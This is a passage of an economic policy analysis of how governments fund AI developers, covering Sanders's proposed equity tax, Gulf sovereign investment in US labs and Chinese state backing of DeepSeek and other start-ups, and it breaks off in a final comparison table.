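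Despite its name, the tax is also not entirely a one-time event. Whenever a company later issued new shares, including to employees, it would have to give the government an equal number for free. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first round, half of it owned by the government. It sells new shares to raise $10 billion for a project that is worth exactly $10 billion. Because the government gets as many new shares as the investors who paid, the share price falls by a tenth. The existing private owners lose $5 billion, and the government gains $5 billion. The project would have to be worth $20 billion for those owners to break even.

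If the company instead paid for the project with its own cash, the government, as half-owner, would bear half the cost and receive half the return. E. Cary Brown saw the same partnership in a tax with expensing, and it does not discourage the project. Sanders's tax would therefore burden young companies that grow by selling shares the most. Anthropic, for example, would have owed the government one share for every new share it sold in its November offering.

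Start-ups below the threshold would also have to consider the tax. In the earlier example, five start-ups spent $500 on research, and the only winner returned $550. If that winner then crossed the threshold and gave up half its shares, investors would be left with $275, a 45% loss on the $500.

Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 as its only sponsor, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Like Casar's bill, the bill will lapse in January 2027. The incoming Democratic majority could take it up again, but Wyden, who will chair the committee, has his own plan, and Trump prefers voluntary deals.

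### When is a shareholding a tax?

Whether a government stake costs a company's owners anything depends on what the government pays for it. The table compares five ways the government might become a shareholder in a company worth $100 billion (a billion shares at $100 each). In each case the company issues new shares.

| How the government gets its shares | Cash the company receives | Government's stake | Value left to earlier owners |
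|---|---|---|---|
| Company donates 5% | none | 5% | $95 billion |
| Tax takes 50% | none | 50% | $50 billion |
| Government buys $5 billion at $100 a share | $5 billion | 4.8% | $100 billion |
| Government buys $5 billion at $125 a share | $5 billion | 3.8% | $101 billion |
| Government buys $5 billion at $80 a share | $5 billion | 5.9% | $98.8 billion |

Donating shares or paying a tax in shares takes value from the owners without giving the company money to build with. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* illustrates a 50% stake with a company that has 100 shares and must issue another 100 to the Treasury.

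When the government buys shares at the market price, the company gains capital at no cost to its owners. This supports the company only if it could not have raised the money as cheaply elsewhere. The government subsidizes the owners if it pays more than the market price and takes some of their wealth if it pays less. Intel's deal most resembles the last row. If the company in the table had been expecting a $5 billion grant, its owners' shares would have been worth $105 billion, so swapping the grant for a sale of shares at $80 would cost them $6.2 billion.

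A government that owns shares in a company gains when the company's value rises, however it got the shares. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* gives the example of a 2% stake worth $60 billion in a $3 trillion company. A safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $6 billion.

The stake would also weaken the case for a tax. If the government owned half of the reference developer, half of the $3 billion in tax it collected each year would come out of its own share of the profits. Officials who wanted the shares to gain value might lower the tax or offset it with more support.

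A government stake could also strengthen lenders' hopes of a rescue and so lower the company's interest rate. For OpenAI, this would be worth much less than the shares it gave away. If the gift lowered its interest rate by one percentage point on $100 billion of debt, OpenAI would save $1 billion a year. At a 10% return, those yearly savings would be worth about $10 billion today, less than a quarter of the $42.6 billion gift. Sanders's bill would bar the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still use other federal money.

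### The case against, and the replies

Sacks opposed government stakes as firmly as he had opposed a bailout. In posts quoted in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026), he warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He feared that a government in control of AI could watch its citizens, rewrite history and reward people for approved behaviour. He argued that America would not really have won the race if it beat China but ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

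Sanders answers that a handful of billionaires already hold this power and the public has no say in how they use it. His bill also tries to prevent any one person from controlling the shares. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect, and the commission would publish its votes every quarter. But a party that controlled both chambers of Congress would draw up all seven lists. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also shows that an administration can put great pressure on a developer without owning any shares. Sacks's fear therefore already applies to some extent, though a seat on every board would make such pressure easier to apply and harder to detect.

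Others object that the government would be a poor regulator of companies it partly owned. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, told NOTUS that the government might avoid safety rules that lowered the value of its investment. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says Washington also buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them.

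The law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah finds some objections to government stakes exaggerated. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, he cites the economist Dean Baker's point that an ordinary corporate tax already makes the government a partner with a 21% share of profits and losses. By that reasoning, Washington already has a financial interest in AI companies doing well. But that interest is weaker than it sounds, because the largest companies pay far less than 21% and future tax payments have no market price that officials can check.

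Avi-Yonah thinks the best reason for the government to own shares is the power to regulate companies from the inside. He would go further than Bearer-Friend and his co-author Sarah Polcz, whose work inspired Sanders's bill, by giving the government a "golden share", a special share that carries control rights. This is a reasonable reply to Purser if the government uses the power for safety. A donated 5% stake with little influence would be worse, because the government would have a reason to want a high share price but little ability to make the company more careful. The public fund that OpenAI has proposed would reduce this conflict of interest by investing in a wide range of companies, including many that only use AI.

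The American Action Forum also worries that if the government sat on every developer's board, its representatives might steer the whole industry and discourage companies from competing. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same goals. Customers might pay more if companies competed less, though people who think developers are racing too fast might welcome weaker competition.

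Avi-Yonah also warns that if AI did serious harm, voters might blame a government that owned part of the company and had not stopped it. That risk could make officials more careful, but the yearly payments would discourage caution. If AI shares fell by 10%, a $1,000 payment would shrink by about $100, and a politician whose safety rule had caused the fall would have to defend the rule to every recipient.

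## What does Gulf sovereign money change?

Gulf governments have put billions of dollars into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, apparently on much the same terms as private investors. Capital on those terms does little to offset a tax, because the developers could have raised it elsewhere at about the same price. State-funded data centres could do more if they sold computing power cheaply.

### Who owns what

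Abu Dhabi invests in AI mainly through MGX, a firm that the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded in 2024. MGX owns shares in all three developers, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, has invested in Anthropic and xAI. HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, has invested in xAI.

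| Funding round | Size | Company's valuation | Gulf state investors | Amount from the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | MGX | not announced |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | MGX | at most $12 billion |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Qatar | not announced |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX, Qatar | not announced |
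| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, Qatar | not announced |
| xAI, early 2026 | $20 billion | not announced | HUMAIN, MGX, Qatar | $3 billion from HUMAIN, others not announced |

HUMAIN supplied 15% of xAI's $20 billion funding round. It later exchanged its stake for SpaceX shares, according to *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026). Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) reports that xAI did not disclose how much the other investors contributed or how much of the round was debt.

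MGX probably invested a few billion dollars at most in OpenAI's $122 billion round in 2026. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That left $12 billion for all other investors. MGX was one of five firms leading a portion of the round worth about $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). It had also bought OpenAI shares in earlier rounds.

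Anthropic's announcements name MGX and the Qatari fund but give no amounts, though MGX's profit allows a rough estimate of its stake. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) cites a spokesperson as saying that MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, invested over a similar period. It put in more than $4.5 billion and held shares worth about $15 billion at the offer price, according to Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’*. If MGX's money grew as fast as GIC's, MGX invested about $7 billion and ended the first day with about $27 billion of shares, or 1.5% of the company.

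MGX can now invest money from outside investors too. In July 2026 it closed a $49 billion fund, $4 billion above its target, with backers from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (Tolomia, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI*). Some of those backers are other Gulf sovereign wealth funds, and it is unclear how much of the money came from governments.

Only part of the fund will reach developers, because it also invests in chips and data centres. MGX plans to spend around $10 billion a year. AI companies had raised $416.6 billion in 2026 by early July, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*.

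### What Section 892 exempts

Section 892 of the US tax code exempts foreign governments and their sovereign wealth funds from federal tax on investment income. The exemption does not cover income from "commercial activity", such as running a business, or from a "controlled commercial entity", according to DLA Piper's *Final and proposed Treasury regulations published under Section 892 of the Code* (2025).

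A business is a controlled commercial entity if a foreign government owns at least half of it, by value or votes, or effectively controls it in some other way. Qatar's dividends from Anthropic would be exempt from tax if it owned 2% of the company, but not if it owned 50%.

The Treasury updated the rules with final regulations on 15 December 2025. A partnership's commercial activity now counts as the activity of every partner except those with a "qualified partnership interest", roughly a passive share with no role in management, according to EY's *UST issues IRC 892 rules on foreign govs’ U.S. investment income*. The regulations generally apply to tax years beginning on or after that date, according to the law firm White & Case.

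Eversheds Sutherland's *Foreign sovereign investors alert* describes two other changes the Treasury proposed. The first would presume that a government buying debt is doing business, unless it can show otherwise. The second would define when a government has effective control of a company. A fund that lent heavily to a developer and could veto its decisions might then lose the exemption, even with a small shareholding. The rules therefore give the Gulf funds a reason to stay passive.

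Some of the Gulf investors may not qualify for the exemption. A fund counts as part of a foreign government only if that government wholly owns it. MGX may fail this test because G42, one of its founders, has private shareholders, including Microsoft. HUMAIN probably couldn't claim the exemption either, because building and running data centres is a business. The Qatari fund has a much clearer case.

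The exemption also saves less tax than it might seem to. Even without Section 892, foreign companies usually owe no American tax on gains from selling shares in an American company. For a small shareholder, the exemption mainly saves the 30% tax on dividends, and fast-growing AI developers rarely pay dividends.

A tax on the developer still reduces a tax-exempt shareholder's return, because the developer pays it before shareholders receive anything. Suppose a Gulf fund owns 2% of the reference developer, which pays out its whole $15 billion annual profit. The fund receives $300 million a year, and a 20% profit tax would cut that to $240 million.

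An American with the same stake who paid 20% tax on her dividends would lose less than a tax-exempt shareholder, because her tax bill would shrink along with her dividends. Her income after tax would fall from $240 million to $192 million, a loss of $48 million.

Section 892 would not protect the funds from a tax paid in shares either. If Sanders's plan took half of Anthropic, MGX's estimated $27 billion stake would fall to about $13.5 billion.

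The exemption can still make sovereign money cheaper for a developer that pays dividends. To keep 8% after a 20% tax, an American investor needs the developer to earn 10%, while an exempt fund needs only 8%. On $60 billion of capital, that difference would save the reference developer $1.2 billion a year. But American pension funds and university endowments are also largely exempt, so developers can find such investors at home. Because Section 892 already exists, it cannot offset a new tax unless Congress makes it more generous.

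### Do the funds accept lower returns?

The reference developer would need $60 billion of capital at five percentage points below the market return to offset its $3 billion tax bill. If MGX put its entire $49 billion fund into the developer at that discount, the developer would save $2.45 billion a year. HUMAIN's $3 billion, at the same discount, would save the developer $150 million a year.

An investor who accepts a lower return will pay more for the same shares. If a share is likely to be worth $161 in five years, an investor who needs 10% a year will pay up to $100 for it today, and one who accepts 5% will pay up to $126. But investors in the same funding round usually pay the same price, so a fund that accepts 5% would pay $100 like everyone else and keep the extra return. The developer would gain only if demand from such funds pushed up the price for the whole round.

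MGX seems to want ordinary profits. According to Varghese, its spokesperson said that buying in several rounds had helped keep its average price for Anthropic attractive. A fund that meant to subsidise Anthropic would have little reason to care about the price. NDTV also reports that MGX was designed to work like a global asset manager, raising money from institutions as well as from its founders. Those institutions would probably invest elsewhere if MGX deliberately accepted half the market return.

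Gulf sovereign funds have sometimes supplied cheap capital by mistake. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala put large sums into SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which backed companies like WeWork, an office company that later went bankrupt, on terms that investors came to regret. Gulf funds could be making the same mistake with AI developers now, but so could every other investor who paid the same price.

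Without MGX, Anthropic could probably have sold the same shares to other investors for almost the same price. Orders for its November offering came to nearly seven times the shares on sale, according to a Bloomberg report in Gulf News. *Anthropic shares indicate about 20% higher on gray market trading* (Lipschultz and Cha, 2026) reports that the company and its founders raised $107.3 billion, including a $26 billion private sale to investors such as Nvidia and Google.

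That might change in a slump. Nvidia's shares had fallen 26% that month amid worries about technology spending. If private investors began demanding returns of 20% a year, a state fund that still accepted 10% would be offering a real subsidy. Gulf money could therefore offset more of a tax that took effect during a slump than of one that took effect during a boom.

In ordinary times, the Gulf funds could offset a tax on AI profits only by responding with better investment terms for AI companies, which they would do only if they wanted something besides profit.

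### Chips and data centres

Gulf governments hope AI will help replace oil as a source of income. Saudi Arabia wants AI to account for 12% of its economy by the end of the decade, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is aiming for 40% by 2031, according to Hancock. Neither country can come close to these ambitious targets without advanced American chips.

Nvidia needs an American export licence to sell its most advanced chips to the Gulf, so Washington can ask for something in return. In a May 2025 agreement, the UAE promised to help pay for data centres in the United States at least as powerful as the ones it builds at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that MGX plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio in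 the United States.

A fund might accept a lower return on its American investments in exchange for a licence. Suppose the licence lets a Gulf government build a $10 billion data centre that earns two percentage points more than the money would earn elsewhere. The licence is then worth $200 million a year. To get it, the government might agree to invest $3 billion in an American developer at five points below the market return, which would cost it $150 million a year.

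The 2025 agreement does not require such a discount. The UAE can keep its promise by building American data centres and charging full price for them. But in future agreements, Washington could demand cheap capital for American developers, perhaps after taxing them. Gulf states would then pay for the offset, and the United States would give up some control over where advanced chips go.

The largest Gulf project involving an American developer is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Stargate UAE is planned to use one gigawatt of power, and the surrounding campus could eventually use five. The first chips arrived in May 2026, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start running by the end of the year.

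Hancock puts the cost of the entire campus at about $30 billion. That seems low for five gigawatts and may be closer to the cost of the first gigawatt. If state investors supplied $30 billion and accepted an annual return of 5% instead of 10%, they would give up $1.5 billion a year. If they passed all of that on to the reference developer through lower prices for computing power, it would offset half of the developer's tax.

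It is unclear whether OpenAI will pay less in Abu Dhabi than elsewhere. The Gulf has cheap energy, but its governments also want to earn money from these data centres. Even at the same price, Gulf sites would become more attractive if Congress adopted a tax like Senator Wyden's on data centres in the United States. A tax on revenue or profits would give developers much less reason to move their computing abroad.

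MGX is also paying for data centres outside the Gulf. It joined other investors in buying the American company Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion, and they have since committed another $5 billion to expand it. In France, MGX plans to help develop up to three gigawatts of capacity, with priority access for the French AI developer Mistral. Priority access is valuable to Mistral even at the market price, because companies that can pay for computing power cannot always get it when chips are scarce.

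Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research group, calls the Gulf an "external accelerator" for the United States. That may be true of data centres, which the Gulf states can pay for and approve quickly. But any data centres they would have built anyway do not offset a tax on AI.

### War and oil

Fortune reported that Gulf funds had increased their investment abroad despite the 2026 conflict with Iran, which the United States and Europe had feared would reduce it. MGX's investments fit that report. The fund helped lead OpenAI's funding round in March, joined Anthropic's in May and bought more Anthropic shares in November.

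That is limited evidence about the war's effect. Large funds often agree to deals months before they announce them, and some of MGX's money now comes from outside the Gulf. MGX might also have invested more without the war.

A war in the Gulf can raise or lower a government's oil revenue. If the price rises by 30% but exports fall by 10%, revenue rises by 17%. With the same price rise, revenue falls by 35% if exports fall by half. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can send some of their oil through pipelines that avoid the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea route out of the Gulf. Qatar ships its gas through the strait, so a long closure would probably hurt its income more.

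Even then, Qatar could keep investing in AI for a while. Its fund manages more than $580 billion, according to Zawya, so a $10 billion investment would be less than 2% of its assets. But if Qatar needed money for public services at home, it might sell its stake in an AI developer. A developer that relied on Gulf capital to offset a tax would therefore take on the risk of war and low oil prices.

### Anthropic changes its position

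Semafor reports that Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reports that the company had accepted the Qatari fund as a "significant" investor by September 2025.

Dario Amodei had explained the change to staff that July, in a message Wired obtained. He accepted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. Its rivals were already taking the money. He wanted purely financial investments that gave the funds no control over the company. He still opposed building large AI training centres in the Gulf, because authoritarian governments could use them to gain military power or pressure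 democracies.

Amodei conceded part of the case against taking Gulf money. A fund without voting rights can still influence a company that hopes it will invest again. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so the fund's decisions may not always be purely financial. Critics can also fairly call it inconsistent to warn that authoritarian governments may misuse AI while helping some of them profit from it.

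The argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money is weaker now that the company has large cash reserves. But Amodei could not have known in July 2025 how fast the company would grow, and some of that cash came from rounds that Gulf funds joined. Accepting the money was easier to justify in 2025 than in the 2026 rounds, when Anthropic had many more investors to choose from.

Now that its shares trade on the Nasdaq, Anthropic has much less say over who owns them. It can still refuse Gulf investors board seats, special access to its models or a promise to build data centres in their countries. Such terms would do more than a 1.5% stake to help Gulf backers push a developer to race harder.

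## How does China back its AI developers?

China's government buys shares in AI developers, as the Gulf funds do, cuts their taxes and lowers the price of their computing power. But China's best-known developer, DeepSeek, raised about four-fifths of its 2026 funding from private investors. The published amounts of state support are also small compared with what American technology companies spend on data centres.

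### Promised money and spent money

Much of the state's capital moves through government guidance funds, which national and local governments set up to invest in industries they want to grow. Wang explains in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that national funds rarely pick companies themselves. They invest in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds, typically run by private venture capitalists who choose the companies.

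The totals quoted for these funds are mostly promises. By the end of 2024, investors had pledged 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) to China's 2,178 guidance funds. Excluding funds for infrastructure partnerships, they had pledged 6.44 trillion yuan, or 62% of the 10.39 trillion target. The funds have probably received less than investors pledged, and most of the money had nothing to do with AI. Wang says nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related companies between 2000 and 2023.

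Three national funds matter most for AI:

| Fund | Announced | What is public about its spending |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, for chips (2014, 2019 and 2024) | 687 billion yuan ($98 billion) in three phases | Stakes in chip makers such as SMIC and YMTC and in their suppliers |
| National AI fund (January 2025) | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | About $150 million in DeepSeek, and other projects without a published total |
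| National venture capital guidance fund (2025) | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | More than 25 deals in AI, drugs, quantum computing and other fields |

The Big Fund, formally the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, helps AI developers only if it leads to better or cheaper Chinese chips. The national AI fund covers areas ranging from chips and data to robots and self-driving cars, so model developers compete with many other companies for its money. According to The Wire China, its 60 billion yuan came out of the Big Fund's third phase, so adding the two funds together counts that money twice.

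Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an official at China's industry ministry said the national AI fund had invested in a group of good projects. Sina News' *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) notes that he did not name the companies or say how much they received.

Even if the fund invested all $8.2 billion in the reference developer and accepted a return five percentage points below the market's, the developer would save only $410 million a year, about a seventh of its $3 billion tax bill.

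### Tax breaks, vouchers and cheap power

China's main tax breaks are open to companies in many industries. The standard corporate tax rate is 25%, but companies approved as high-technology enterprises pay 15%. Approval depends partly on how much a company spends on research and how many of its staff work on it. The lower rate would save the reference developer $1.5 billion a year on its $15 billion of profit.

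Companies can also deduct most research costs twice. If an approved company spends 100 yuan on research, it subtracts 200 yuan from its taxable profit and saves 30 yuan of tax. If the research brings in 110 yuan a year later, the company pays 16.5 yuan of tax and keeps 93.5, a return of 34% on the 70 yuan it spent after the tax saving. China isn't unusual in this, since American law also subsidises research, as the negative tax rates calculated by the Congressional Research Service show.

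A profitable company such as Tencent can use both tax breaks at once, while an approved start-up can carry its losses forward for ten years. Neither break in its present form would offset a new tax.

Local governments can help a start-up sooner, through compute vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting chips from a data centre. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of these vouchers in 2025. Even if one developer received all of it, that would be less than 3% of the reference tax bill, though vouchers do lower the cost of a developer's next training run.

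Some provinces also subsidise electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting the power bills of some large data centres by up to half if they used Chinese chips. These chips need more electricity for the same work. If a job uses 100 yuan of electricity on Nvidia chips and 140 yuan on Chinese ones, halving the larger bill to 70 yuan saves the developer 30 yuan compared with using Nvidia. If the Chinese chips are also slower, the subsidy may only make up for the inconvenience of using them.

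### Who paid for DeepSeek?

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous in early 2025 for cheap models that could compete with American ones. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had funded the company through his hedge fund and turned down outside investors for years. In 2026 he raised outside money twice.

Early reports exaggerated the state's part in DeepSeek's first funding round. In May, *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) named the Big Fund as lead investor, but when the round closed in June, the largest investor was Liang. The state's contribution came from the national AI fund, which had once planned to lead the round but invested only about $150 million, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.

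State-backed investors played a much larger part in the second round. The table combines the amounts reported in June with figures The Information obtained in October, which World Journal's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場* cites.

| Billion yuan | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | about 20 | none reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL (a battery maker) and its chairman | 5 | 10 |
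| State-backed investors | about 1 (2%) | about 28.5 (27%) |
| Others | about 15 | about 57 |
| Total | about 51 | 105.5 |

The telecoms company China Mobile and the broker CITIC Securities, both state-backed, each put 8 billion yuan into the second round. Across both rounds, state-backed investors supplied 18.8% of the money, technology companies 41.9%, private investment firms 26.5% and Liang 12.8%.

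DeepSeek could have met its original fundraising target without the state's money. It increased that target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion while it was talking to investors, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Without the state-backed investors, it would still have raised 77 billion yuan.

Liang kept control of DeepSeek in its first funding round by requiring most outside investors to put their money into a partnership that he manages. They received no votes and cannot sell for five years. The national AI fund invested directly, and Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026) reports that the fund was the only outside investor to avoid both conditions.

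The second round worked in much the same way. ITHome's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) cites company records from November showing that 31 investors had joined a partnership run by a company that is 99% owned by Liang. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that some state investors stayed out because of this structure, and that those who joined had almost no room to negotiate.

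Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) reports that Liang's stake fell from 81.65% to 67.4%. DeepSeek had increased its registered capital by 21.1%, and 81.65% divided by 1.211 is 67.4%, so he seems to have neither bought nor sold shares in the second round. Bloomberg values the company at $86 billion, while World Journal's figure of 615.5 billion yuan is about $91 billion. Most of the difference depends on whether the round raised 100 billion yuan or 105.5 billion, and DeepSeek has confirmed neither amount.

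The state may invest in DeepSeek for something other than shareholder votes. In The Wire China, law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Beijing wants to coordinate the company with the rest of China's AI industry. DeepSeek has adapted its V4 models to run on Huawei's chips, which gives developers who build on those models a reason to buy the same chips. But DeepSeek did this work before it had any state shareholders, and American limits on chip sales had already given it a strong reason to make Chinese chips work.

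### How to count indirect state ownership

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) found that eighteen government bodies together held 18.1% of the Chinese operating company of Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi chatbot. They held it indirectly, so the company looks private from its list of thirteen direct shareholders, none of which is a government body.

Indirect stakes are calculated by multiplying the stakes along each chain of ownership. Reuters' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026) gives the example of Anhui Korrun, a private luggage maker. It invested 40 million yuan in a 2.9 billion yuan fund, giving it about 1.4% of the fund. The fund held 0.8265% of DeepSeek, so Anhui Korrun's indirect stake was 0.0114%.

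WireScreen calculated a stake of this kind for each government body and added them up to get the 18.1%. The national pension reserve fund had the largest stake, at 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau at 2.7%. A district office had the smallest, at 0.1%. The total excludes state enterprises (4.5%) and guidance funds (3.6%), which WireScreen lists separately.

Another method counts control and can give a very different answer. If a city owns 60% of a fund that holds 10% of a developer, its indirect stake is 60% of 10%, or 6%. But if the city's majority lets it decide how the fund votes, it controls the whole 10%. If it owned 40% of the fund, its indirect stake would be 4%, and it might control none of the developer's votes. In many such funds, a private manager casts the votes regardless of how much of the fund the city owns.

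The state would therefore gain from its 18.1% stake if Moonshot did well, but the stake is little evidence of who runs the company. The founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8% of the same company. The pension fund, which accounts for two-fifths of the state's share, presumably wants a good return. WireScreen's figures leave out the group's holding company abroad, where foreign and venture investors usually hold their shares, so the state's share of the whole group could be smaller.

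In DeepSeek's second funding round, a partnership bought about 17.3% of the company. If state-backed investors supplied 27% of the partnership's money, they indirectly hold about 4.7% of DeepSeek, and the national AI fund holds roughly another 0.2%. The state's actual share would be smaller, because this estimate counts China Mobile and CITIC Securities as wholly state-owned, though both have private shareholders.

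The state's position differs a great deal among the five start-ups that WireScreen considers China's leading independent developers:

| Developer | Founders' position | State share | Some large technology investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 51.8% | 18.1% | Tencent, Alibaba |
| DeepSeek | 67.4% | about 5% | Tencent |
| Zhipu | 30.2%, held by eight shareholders acting together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Tencent, Meituan |
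| StepFun | not stated | Shanghai state funds, share not stated | Tencent |
| MiniMax | control through extra votes | none listed | Alibaba (12.6%), Tencent |

None of the five began as a state company, but Moonshot's state support has kept growing. Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, reports that Moonshot added China Mobile and funds linked to Beijing and Shanghai as investors in the spring of 2026, in a funding round led by the venture arm of Meituan, a private food delivery company.

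### Why state money replaced foreign money

Lazarus cites a count by the data company PitchBook, in which government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. The count includes any deal that such an investor joined, even if it supplied only a small share of the money. Lazarus does not define "government-linked", and the total could change considerably depending on whether the term covers listed companies such as China Mobile.

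The state's role grew as the market shrank. The number of AI deals fell from 1,408 in 2021 to just over 1,000 in 2025, according to PitchBook's *Where capital is flowing in China’s AI market* (2026). Government-linked investors joined about one in seven of the 2025 deals. Private venture capital still takes part in the most deals, according to Crowdfund Insider's *China’s AI Venture Market Continues to Consolidate around Key Sectors*.

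Wang reports that deals with a foreign investor fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. Much of the decline came as relations between the United States and China got worse, before President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI in August 2023. The limits took effect only in January 2025, but some investors left early because they expected them.

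Chinese policy also drove private money away. New rules in 2018 restricted the savings products that had supplied much of the domestic capital. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and then turned to other internet companies. The US government also threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, which made it harder for investors to sell their stakes. By 2024 state-owned investors were supplying 82% of new money for venture funds.

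Beijing added its own limits in April 2026, when its planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without permission. This followed Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus.

State capital filled part of the gap that foreign investors left, but this is weak evidence of what would happen after a tax. Foreign investors left mainly because of legal and political risk. An investor barred by law can't invest whatever the return, whereas a taxed investor will stay if the project still earns enough. The Chinese government also had its own reasons to spend more. It had named AI a strategic technology in 2017, before most of the foreign money left, and it set up the national AI fund days after the United States tightened its limits on chip sales. It might have invested just as much if every foreign investor had stayed.

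The replacement was also slow. The value of Chinese AI deals fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $7.8 billion in 2023, and was still only $10 billion to $11 billion in 2025. If a government responded to a tax that slowly, developers could be short of capital for several years.

### Private money and waste

Private funding recovered strongly in 2026. Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, according to United Daily News' *陸上半年AI融資市佔近五成 投資界* (2026). That count comes from a different database than PitchBook's and appears to be much broader. One investor complained that start-ups now quote him different prices for signing within three days, seven days or a month, and start-ups that can set such terms do not need the state to rescue them.

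Tencent has invested in all five of the start-ups that WireScreen studied, and Alibaba in three, although both companies build competing models. Tencent invested 20 billion yuan in DeepSeek, about twenty times as much as the national AI fund did. According to The Wire China, Alibaba has made some of its investments partly in cloud computing credits. These credits give developers computing power but tie them to Alibaba's data centres, much as state capital can tie them to Chinese chips.

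The stock market is another source of private money. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July MiniMax had raised another HK$16 billion there. PitchBook finds that Hong Kong has become the main place for Chinese AI companies to list. DeepSeek is preparing to sell shares in Shanghai.

State funds have also wasted a lot of money. Local officials change jobs every three to five years and want results before they move, so they tend to back whatever is already popular. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. Wang reports that many data centres have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 such projects.

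Guidance funds are meant to invest for the long term, with lives of 15 to 20 years, but the money often reaches companies on harsher terms. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors demand their money back with interest if the company misses a target, such as a date for listing its shares. In about two-thirds of those deals, the founder is personally liable. These terms make the investment more like a loan, so investors take on little of the risk that research might fail.

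Wang nonetheless thinks the system works as industrial policy, because overbuilding drives down prices and spreads the technology. About 500 Chinese electric-car ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed, but the survivors became very competitive abroad. In AI, the price of using models through Chinese developers' services fell by more than 90%. This is good evidence that state money can speed up the use of AI, but weaker evidence that it can advance the frontier, since 130 similar models probably did less to advance it than a few well-funded ones would have.

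### How the sums compare

Senator Wyden's staff put data-centre spending by the largest technology companies at roughly $700 billion in 2026. At that rate, these amounts would last for:

| Chinese funding | Amount | Time at $700 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed money in DeepSeek, both rounds | about $4.4 billion | 2 days |
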